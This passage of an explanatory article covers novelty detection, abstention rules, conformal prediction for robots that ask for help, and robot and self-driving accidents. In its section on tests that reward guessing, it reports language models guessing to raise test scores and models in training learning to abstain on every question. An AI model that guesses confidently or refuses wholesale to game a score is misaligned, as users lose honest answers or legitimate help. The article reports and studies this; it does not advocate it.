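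| Dataset | Tuned, usual check | Tuned, new outsiders | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, tuning made the detector worse at finding new outsiders because it had learned to recognise particular outside datasets. Engineers who tuned a food robot on plastic cups could similarly end up with a detector that recognises cups rather than unfamiliar objects in general. Lee and Kang found no such loss when developers chose only one constant on a separate validation dataset, so light tuning seems safe.

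### Five hundred false alarms

A detector that looks accurate in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because most inputs are familiar. Suppose a food scanner takes 10,000 readings a day and ten of them are of unlisted objects. Its detector flags 5% of familiar readings and catches 95% of unlisted ones, which is better than any detector did on the ImageNet near misses. It would still raise about 500 false alarms a day and only nine or ten correct ones.

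False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500
True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Only about one alarm in 54 is real, so a person who checked them all would soon expect each one to be false. If the unlisted objects were as hard to spot as the ImageNet near misses were for the best trained classifier, the detector would catch three or four of the ten and still raise 500 false alarms. To catch 95% of the unlisted objects and have half its alarms be real, the detector could flag only about one familiar reading in a thousand.

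The same detector would do well at a press event where visitors put their hands on the sensor. If half of the 10,000 readings were of unlisted objects, it would raise 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones. AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common unlisted objects are, so they are the same in both settings, and developers also need to estimate how often unlisted objects will appear.

Errors in repeated readings of the same object are seldom independent, as the household robot's readings showed. An unusually fatty slice of ham is just as fatty the second time, so the detector is likely to flag it again. Taking a second reading and raising an alarm only if the detector flags both therefore removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, false alarms would fall from 500 to 25 and true ones only from 9.5 to nine.

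### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to deriving novelty scores from a classifier at all. A distance in the features shows whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, and a softmax share shows whether it gives two names similar probabilities. Neither shows whether the input came from outside the training distribution, and they argue that no adjustment to the formulas can change this.

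Their evidence includes a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily because its training hadn't required it to learn how they differ. Mahalanobis distance picked out dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. The researchers also trained a separate program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs to see how well any straight boundary could separate them. Even this program made many errors on difficult outsiders. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the most useful features were different for each set of outsiders, and a developer doesn't know in advance which outsiders will turn up.

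But the features needn't come from the classifier. A network that has learned from a broad range of photographs is more likely to represent the difference between a cat and a dog, which may explain the strong results with DINOv3. Food chemists can likewise model a whole spectrum, including wavelengths that don't help to separate the listed foods. Li and colleagues examined larger models and more data and concluded that these don't remove the underlying mismatch. The two sets of results are compatible, because better features have made inputs very unlike the training data much easier to catch, but the best detectors still miss most of the unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data in ImageNet tests.

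A second limit comes from the measurements and applies to every detector. If hands and ham produced exactly the same range of readings with the same frequencies, any rule that accepted 95% of ham would accept 95% of hands. More generally, let D be the largest difference between the share of ham and the share of hands that any rule could accept. Then

share of hands accepted ≥ share of ham accepted − D

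If D is 30 percentage points, a detector that passes 95% of ham must also pass at least 65% of hands. Only a different measurement, such as a photograph or the object's temperature, can increase D.

No single detector can work against every kind of unfamiliar object. A useful detector has to accept some range of readings, or it would reject all food, and an unlisted object whose readings all fall inside that range will always pass. Developers can change which objects pass by changing the features or the limit, but some unlisted objects could still get through. Lee and Kang cite related theoretical work from 2022 by Fang and colleagues, which found no general guarantee that a rule fitted against one kind of outsider will work against another. These results rule out any claim that a detector catches everything unfamiliar, but a detector may still work well against the objects a particular machine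 is likely to be given.

Another objection is that an unfamiliar input may do no harm. Bacon in a thicker wrapper than usual is unfamiliar to the robot, but if the robot still calls it bacon, an alarm only wastes time. In many applications, users care more about whether the machine is about to make a mistake than about whether the input is new. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison, this time counting blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of listed classes as familiar, since a classifier ought to cope with them. All the methods performed significantly worse.

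### Failure detectors for robots

For a robot that has to complete a task, a mistake is clearly defined as failing the task, so researchers have begun to build detectors that predict failure while the robot is still moving. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) points out that novelty alone is a poor predictor of failure, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in one that looks normal.

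A system for robots that run on vision-language-action models combines two scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's features at each moment and those from its training demonstrations, so it can trigger an alarm before the robot does anything odd.

The second score measures how much the robot's successive plans disagree. Such a robot typically predicts a series of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again. If it plans ten steps and carries out five, the last five steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. The program compares the two sets of predicted gripper positions and divides the difference by a measure of the gripper's speed, because a two-centimetre disagreement matters more in slow, precise work. A robot may change its plan once for a good reason, so the program smooths the score over time and responds only to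 persistent disagreement. The system raises an alarm when either score exceeds its limit.

The researchers tested the detector on six real tasks with two models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, and recorded about 80 runs for each policy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a real failure, and recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores roughly the share of runs that fail, so the figures are best compared within a row. The last column shows STAC, an earlier method that samples many possible plans and compares their distributions.

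| Task and model | Feature distance | Plan agreement | Combined | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The combination was seldom the best in its row, but it avoided the worst results of its parts. STAC's scores ranged from 0.98 on one task to 0.18 on another with the same robot model. STAC was too slow to run live with the researchers' 32 sampled plans, so they tested it on recordings. Plan agreement did better than feature distance on the blocks, which required precise movements, and worse on the drawer, a long task with several stages. None of the detectors did well on the cups with π0.5.

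*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor for failures that nobody listed beforehand. Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the robot at work. The model may detect when a robot is smoothly and consistently doing the wrong thing. SAFE learns from recordings of both successes and failures. Seligmann and colleagues consider the need for recorded failures a drawback, because collecting them is expensive and can be dangerous.

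The detectors are also vulnerable to distribution shift. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that a detector with limits set under the original conditions may warn too late, or not at all, when the scene or the wording of the instructions changes. The paper proposes training a SAFE-style detector on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. This made the warnings more reliable under shift, and altering both helped more than altering either alone. The researchers could also train the detector in simulation, provided they set the final limits using runs on a physical robot.

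## When to withhold an answer or ask a person

A confidence score or a distance prevents errors only if the machine acts on it. When the score is too low or the distance too great, the machine can withhold its answer, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safer routine. Researchers call all of these abstention. A food scanner that always abstained would never make a mistake, but it would be useless, so developers must weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer.

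### Chow's rule

The standard way to weigh them is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper is the usual reference. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best name is right, c_e the cost of a wrong answer and c_r the cost of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p)·c_e on average, while abstaining costs c_r whatever the object is. Answering is cheaper when

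(1 − p)·c_e < c_r, which is the same as p > 1 − c_r/c_e

Suppose a wrong name does the user of the four-food program 10 units of harm, and a request to check the packet does 1. The program should then name an item only if its confidence is at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%. It is 89% confident that the hand is ham, so naming it would do 1.1 units of harm on average, and the program withholds the name. It is 97% confident that the plastic cup is bacon, so naming the cup seems to do only 0.3 units of harm, and the program calls it bacon. The simple novelty detector from the same example, a distance limit of 0.10, would let the program call the hand ham but stop it from naming the cup.

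| Object | Confidence | Bar of 90% | Distance to nearest food | Limit of 0.10 | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of ham (0.66, 0.14) | 93% | Name | 0.06 | Name | Name |
| Fattier slice (0.64, 0.16) | 83% | Withhold | 0.08 | Name | Withhold |
| Hand | 89% | Withhold | 0.07 | Name | Withhold |
| Plastic cup | 97% | Name | 0.43 | Withhold | Withhold |

Together, the two checks stop both the hand and the cup, but they also stop one real slice of ham. The numbers were chosen to produce this result. If the penalty for a wrong name were 9 instead of 10, the bar would fall to 88.9%, and the hand, with an unrounded score of 89.2%, would pass both checks.

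The rule fails on the cup because p must be the true probability of being right, and that probability is zero for any object not on the list. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, though. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the bar is 80%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The score doesn't even have to be a probability, as long as it tends to be higher for right answers. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes tests of this on 15 language models with five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, but their scores still helped predict which answers were right. If a model always gave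 its right answers a score of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8, a bar at 0.85 would separate them. Developers can find such a bar by trying several on labelled examples, provided those examples resemble the inputs the machine will receive.

The harm from a wrong or withheld answer is often as uncertain as the probabilities, and it can change from one input to the next. Failing to identify a wine does little harm, but failing to say whether a biscuit contains nuts may do more. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate penalty for abstaining on each input. Developers who can't put a figure on the harm can instead limit the share of inputs on which the machine may withhold an answer, and minimize errors within that limit.

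### The price of a stricter bar

Raising the confidence bar removes right answers as well as errors. Suppose a calibrated classifier names 100 foods: 40 at 99% confidence, 30 at 95%, 20 at 80% and 10 at 50%. The table shows the results at four bars, with the same costs of 10 and 1.

| Bar | Foods named | Expected wrong names | Error rate among named foods | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.9 | 10.9% | 109 |
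| 60% | 90 | 5.9 | 6.6% | 69 |
| 90% | 70 | 1.9 | 2.7% | 49 |
| 97% | 40 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 64 |

The total is lowest at 90%, as Chow's rule predicts. The strictest bar has the lowest error rate, but it withholds another 30 names, of which 28 or 29 would have been right.

Chow also found how quickly errors increase as a classifier withholds fewer answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that applies his result to quantum measurements, explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to withheld answers equals the chance of error at the limit for answering. For example, when the classifier in the table starts to name the 20 foods at 80%, one in every five names it adds is wrong.

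A stricter bar can raise the error rate when some objects are not on the classifier's list. If visitors add ten unlisted objects and the classifier names each at 99% confidence, all ten names are wrong and no bar in the table removes them. The error rate among named objects is then 19% without a bar, 15% with a bar of 90% and 21% with a bar of 97%. The strictest bar gives the highest error rate because it removes uncertain foods, many of which the classifier would have named correctly, but keeps every unlisted object.

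### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule produces one name or none. Conformal prediction produces a set of names, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use a version with four steps:

1. Hold back N labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the share that the classifier gives to its right name. A high score marks an example on which the classifier did badly.
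3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return every name whose share is at least 1 − q.

With 19 held-back foods and a failure rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the eighteenth score is 0.92, the set includes every name with a share of at least 8%. The slice of ham gets 93% for ham and 6% for Camembert, so its set contains only ham. A reading halfway between the two gets 49% for each, so its set contains both.

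The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right name) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee depends on the new food being exchangeable with the 19 held-back ones, meaning that every order of the 20 foods is equally likely. The new food's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 of them it is no higher than q, so the right name enters the set at least 90% of the time. The shares don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. A poor classifier gets a higher q and therefore larger sets.

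The 90% is an average, so a robot could meet it by including the right name for almost every baguette but for far fewer slices of ham. It is also an average over possible collections of held-back examples, while a real robot has only one collection, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues therefore set a stricter level than they need. With 400 held-back examples, their formula gives a level of about 89% for a 99% chance of achieving at least 85%.

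The guarantee doesn't cover a hand, for two reasons. The 19 held-back examples were all foods, so a hand isn't exchangeable with them, and "hand" isn't on the list of names, so no set can include the right answer. The four-food program would return both ham and Camembert for the hand, which at least suggests doubt, but only bacon for the cup. If one object in five were unlisted, a 90% guarantee for foods would fall to 72% overall.

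In the second step, developers can instead score each reading by its distance from the stored entry for its correct name. Suppose the eighteenth distance is 0.10. The set then contains every food within 0.10 of the new reading. The guarantee for foods is unchanged. The cup's set is now empty, which is a clear sign of trouble, but the hand's set contains only ham.

### A robot that asks for help

Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one of their examples, a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Picking the metal one could start a fire.

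The KnowNo system has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains one step, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose. When the right choice is E, the person supplies the missing step. When the right step is not in the set, the person stops the robot.

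In tasks with several steps, what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not exchangeable. The researchers therefore set aside whole tasks and scored each one by the step where the model gave the right choice its lowest share.

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls on deliberately vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". The target was 85% success, and over 200 trials for each method and type of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closer to it overall than the alternatives. The team then used physical robots to compare KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit. They tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, so that they could compare how often the robot asked for help under each method.

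| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met their targets of 75% for the toy food and 85% for the kitchen. But the robot completed only 76% of its kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of a plan and not whether the arm carries it out successfully. The robot also needed a lot of help, asking at least once in 92% of the toy-food trials, where the instructions revealed only some of the preferences it was supposed to follow.

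In a test without the physical robot, the kitchen robot's language model was replaced with GPT-3.5, which gave poor scores because it was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever they stood for. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

Option E resembles the "none of these" option that a closed-set classifier lacks, but it refers to actions, not objects. The language model works from a written description of the scene, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes this description is correct. If the robot's camera software called a hand "ham", the proposed steps would probably all be ways of handling ham, and the model might assign nearly all the probability to one of them.

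Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested methods that let language models abstain without a list of options or a collection of held-back scenarios, but these methods offer no comparable guarantee. Some train the model itself to abstain, which goes against much of how developers train and test these models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests of language models encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining and answering wrongly both lose one point compared with a right answer, so under Chow's rule the confidence needed to answer is 1 − 1/1, or zero. Any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. The researchers, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked a 2025 version of the DeepSeek chatbot three times for Kalai's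 birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response and may give partial credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains false statements. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes the effect of such scoring on two OpenAI models that took a test called SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, appeared more accurate than a small version of GPT-5, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The small GPT-5 abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

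Guessing begins before the tests, when a language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to invent at least 20% of the birthdays people ask about. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such one-off details with grammar, which recurs often enough for a model to learn. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers who want high test scores have a reason not to do that.

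The proposed remedy is to print a confidence target t in each question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is above t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A wrong answer leaves the model 10 points worse off than a right one, and "I don't know" leaves it 1 point worse off, which are the costs in the four-food example.

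Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, says that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" isn't useful either. Under the proposed scoring, such a model would get zero and score lower than any model that answers only when its confidence is above the target. But training can still produce such a model. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error often learned to abstain quickly, sometimes on every question. Most of their early answers were wrong, so abstaining was the easiest way to raise their scores. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with a moderate reward for abstaining, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

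Early attempts to make one model follow different confidence targets failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a common training method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The model writes several answers to a question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the calculation leaves them unchanged. If the penalty is 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The calculation removes the size of the penalty, which distinguishes a target of 50% from one of 90%.

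He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate the training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They tested a small model on eight sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% of questions to about 49%. The model's average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target.

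Another objection is that AI companies have no financial incentive to fix the problem. Tangermann attributes this argument to Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, in *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. If customers prefer a chatbot that always has an answer, new scoring rules won't change that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes treat all errors alike, although a wrong birthday does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. The scoring also can't correct a model's mistaken estimate of its own chances of being right. A model that assigns 97% probability to a false answer will still give that answer when the target is 90%, as the four-food program does with the cup.

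### Training for caution

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, centres a research agenda on caution in unfamiliar situations. He argues that a system that behaved badly in training would seldom be released, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from a difference between training and use. He allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in testing and harm caused by several systems together when each is safe alone.

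Plaut proposes that a machine should recognise when it is uncertain, ask for help, and do nothing or follow a safe routine until help arrives. Developers could try to cover every situation in training, but the world keeps changing. Plaut also objects to relying on the system to extend its training correctly, because the training data may not determine what is correct. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients, and now there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase and avoiding it are both compatible with everything the robot has learned. Constant supervision would settle such cases, but it needs a person for every machine, and the person may react too slowly.

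Experiments that he and his colleagues have run partly support this. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the program collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. Czempin and colleagues (2026) then let the program hand over to an expert player for the rest of a level. Handing over when the largest softmax share fell below a limit worked fairly well. So did handing over at random with a small probability at every moment, which mostly brings in the expert after a long spell without success. Ensembles and a detector that draws a boundary around the training data did no better than picking levels at random. Moving the coin changes the picture only slightly, which may be why they missed it. Running to the wall did no harm,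 so the random rule had time to bring in the expert, which other tasks may not allow.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models that use software tools, such as web browsers, on 144 simulated tasks. They added a paragraph to the models' instructions telling them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Safety rose by 0.40 on average, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A shorter note that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not test instructions that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come partly from the reminder to be careful.

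Plaut and his colleagues have also proved that asking for help can work in principle, even when a single mistake can't be undone. No machine can learn safely by trial and error if one of two identical-looking doors leads to permanent disaster. But if a mentor can demonstrate the right door, a machine can use a method that brings both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate of its questions toward zero. For example, it might ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in its first million.

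The proof assumes that the machine can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one applies to similar ones. The second assumption can fail badly. A kitchen robot that has learned to slice ham should not slice a hand, however similar the two sensor readings are.

### What asking costs

The simplest drawback of asking a person is delay. The food scanner that raised about 510 alarms a day, nearly all of them false, would keep one person busy for eight and a half hours if each check took a minute. A hundred robots that each asked six one-minute questions an hour would need ten people to answer them. Plaut accepts that one person can supervise only so many machines, and argues that people should use machines in high-stakes work only if they can at least partly supervise them. He also expects commercial pressure to use them anyway.

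A person who answers hundreds of such questions may start to approve the machine's suggestion without looking. The guarantee in KnowNo assumes that the person helps faithfully. If the supervisor in its kitchen experiment always accepted the robot's highest-scoring option, the robot would do exactly what it did when it never asked, and the share of right plans would drop from 87% to 62%. The supervisor would still spend time on two thirds of the tasks, without improving any of them.

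Chow's rule can take this into account. Suppose the person catches a share d of the machine's wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Asking then costs c_r plus the average cost of the errors that slip through, and it is worthwhile only when

p < 1 − c_r/(d·c_e)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and asking a person carries a penalty of 1, the program should answer without asking when its confidence is above 90%, assuming the person catches every error. If the person catches half, the threshold falls to 80%, and the four-food program would name the hand without asking. If the person catches only one error in ten, the threshold is zero and asking is never worthwhile. In this calculation, a careless check is worse than no check, and it may do further harm if it leads others to believe that somebody has examined the object.

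All of this assumes the machine can wait. The tasting robot could have stayed silent indefinitely, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a person takes to understand a question and reply. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding. In such cases, abstaining does more harm with every second, and once that harm equals the harm of an error, the machine should act on its best guess under Chow's rule, however poor the guess is. Plaut's work with Liaw (2026) on learning without a mentor avoids this problem by assuming a fallback that is always safe. In a vehicle or a factory, engineers have to build that fallback in advance, usually as a way to stop safely.

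## Accidents in which machines acted on a wrong reading

When the tasting robot misread a hand, it only said the wrong word, and the person listening knew it was wrong. Other machines turn their readings directly into movement, so a gripper can close or a car can keep its speed before anyone can intervene. Investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting accidents in enough detail to compare what the sensor detected, which labels the software could give and what the machine did next. A wrong label only partly explains these accidents, and in one widely reported death there may have been no wrong label.

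### The worker and the box

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and had come to check that the robot and its sensor were working. The robot's arms gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

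One of the first reports, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), cited the Yonhap news agency as saying that the machine had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes. That was also the police's first theory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

The police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local station says the machine simply moves boxes onto pallets and has no advanced artificial intelligence. A second, anonymous officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security footage showed the man holding a box near the robot, and the officer thought this had probably triggered the machine. The police were still investigating, but early evidence pointed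 to human error more than to a fault in the machine, according to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

The police described the sensor only by its purpose, identifying boxes. A machine like this may need only a beam of light across the place where boxes arrive. When something interrupts the beam, the arm moves there and the gripper closes. Such a sensor has two possible outputs, "something there" and "nothing there", and the programmer has decided in advance that "something" means a box. The machine can't confuse a person with a box because it has no step that compares them.

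The published evidence therefore suggests that the robot reacted to the presence of an object and did not classify the man. If the box in his hands triggered the robot, the reading was correct, because there was a box in front of the sensor. A better box detector would not have saved him, and might have detected that box more reliably. He needed a safeguard that stopped the arm whenever a person was within reach.

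Robots can also cause such accidents without misreading anything. The Asia Business Daily reports that industrial robots killed 29 people and injured 326 in South Korea from 2011 to 2020. In just over half of these cases, the machine caught or pinched the victim. The newspaper also mentions a woman who died while cleaning around a robot that a colleague had accidentally started.

The Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor in Queensland, Australia (2026) reports that on 8 January 2025 a robotic arm at a food packaging company restarted, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its duty to keep workers safe, and a magistrate sentenced it on 29 July 2026. The prosecutor's summary points to a lack of isolation, which means cutting off a machine's power before anyone works near it. The charge did not depend on what any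 sensor had detected.

An unreliable sensor can still contribute to such accidents indirectly. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a death at an American water-bottling plant, where the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a worker. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often blocked these vehicles' sensors. Even if a machine stops safely when its sensor is blocked, somebody has to walk up to it and remove the plastic.

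### One pedestrian, several labels

The record is much fuller for a death in Tempe, Arizona, because the machine logged the labels it assigned to what it detected. At about ten at night on 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system built by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

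The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. The software combined their data and labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if it was unknown, "other". It predicted where an object would go partly from its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

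| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
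| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software kept predicting that the woman was stationary because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It needed at least two positions to calculate movement. If a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and 4.5 metres from it a second later, she is moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second and will reach it in another three seconds. With only the second position, the software cannot detect that she is moving.

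The labels themselves caused a second error. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a few tenths of a second, it could use her movement again, but it then predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to her crossing away from a crosswalk, something Uber's design did not allow for. The software assigned no destination to pedestrians outside crosswalks, but if it had labelled her a pedestrian and kept that label, it could have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross.

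Uber's software had an "other" label, its version of the "none of these" answer that the tasting robot seems to have lacked. The label made matters worse here because of how the software responded to it. When the woman was already partly in the car's lane, the software labelled her "other", treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. A "none of these" answer protects people only if the machine then slows down or takes some other precaution.

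### The second before braking

The software first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, but it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 22 metres. Uber had limited both the braking force, to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car would have needed roughly 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, even if the brakes had responded instantly. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact.

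Even then, the software withheld braking for one second, as it did whenever avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking. During that second it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when the second began. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after that, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

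Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently, which was a reasonable concern. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the list does not show how many followed unnecessary braking.

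Removing the delay alone would have helped little. By the same rough arithmetic, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because its braking could only build up slowly. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at that speed, but braking could have prevented the collision only with earlier recognition.

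After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed its software to keep each object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow hard braking to make a collision less severe. It also let Volvo's emergency braking system run alongside its software. That system had been off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

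Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Uber ran the simulation itself, on an accident its engineers had already studied. Uber had also changed several things at once, so the result can't show which change mattered most.

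The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. If she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

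Uber had therefore put a person in the car in case its classifier failed. She had to notice the failure herself, after many uneventful minutes. She did not notice it, and the car warned her only a fifth of a second before the crash.

### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, five and a half years after the Tempe crash, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a road against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and drove off. The collision threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

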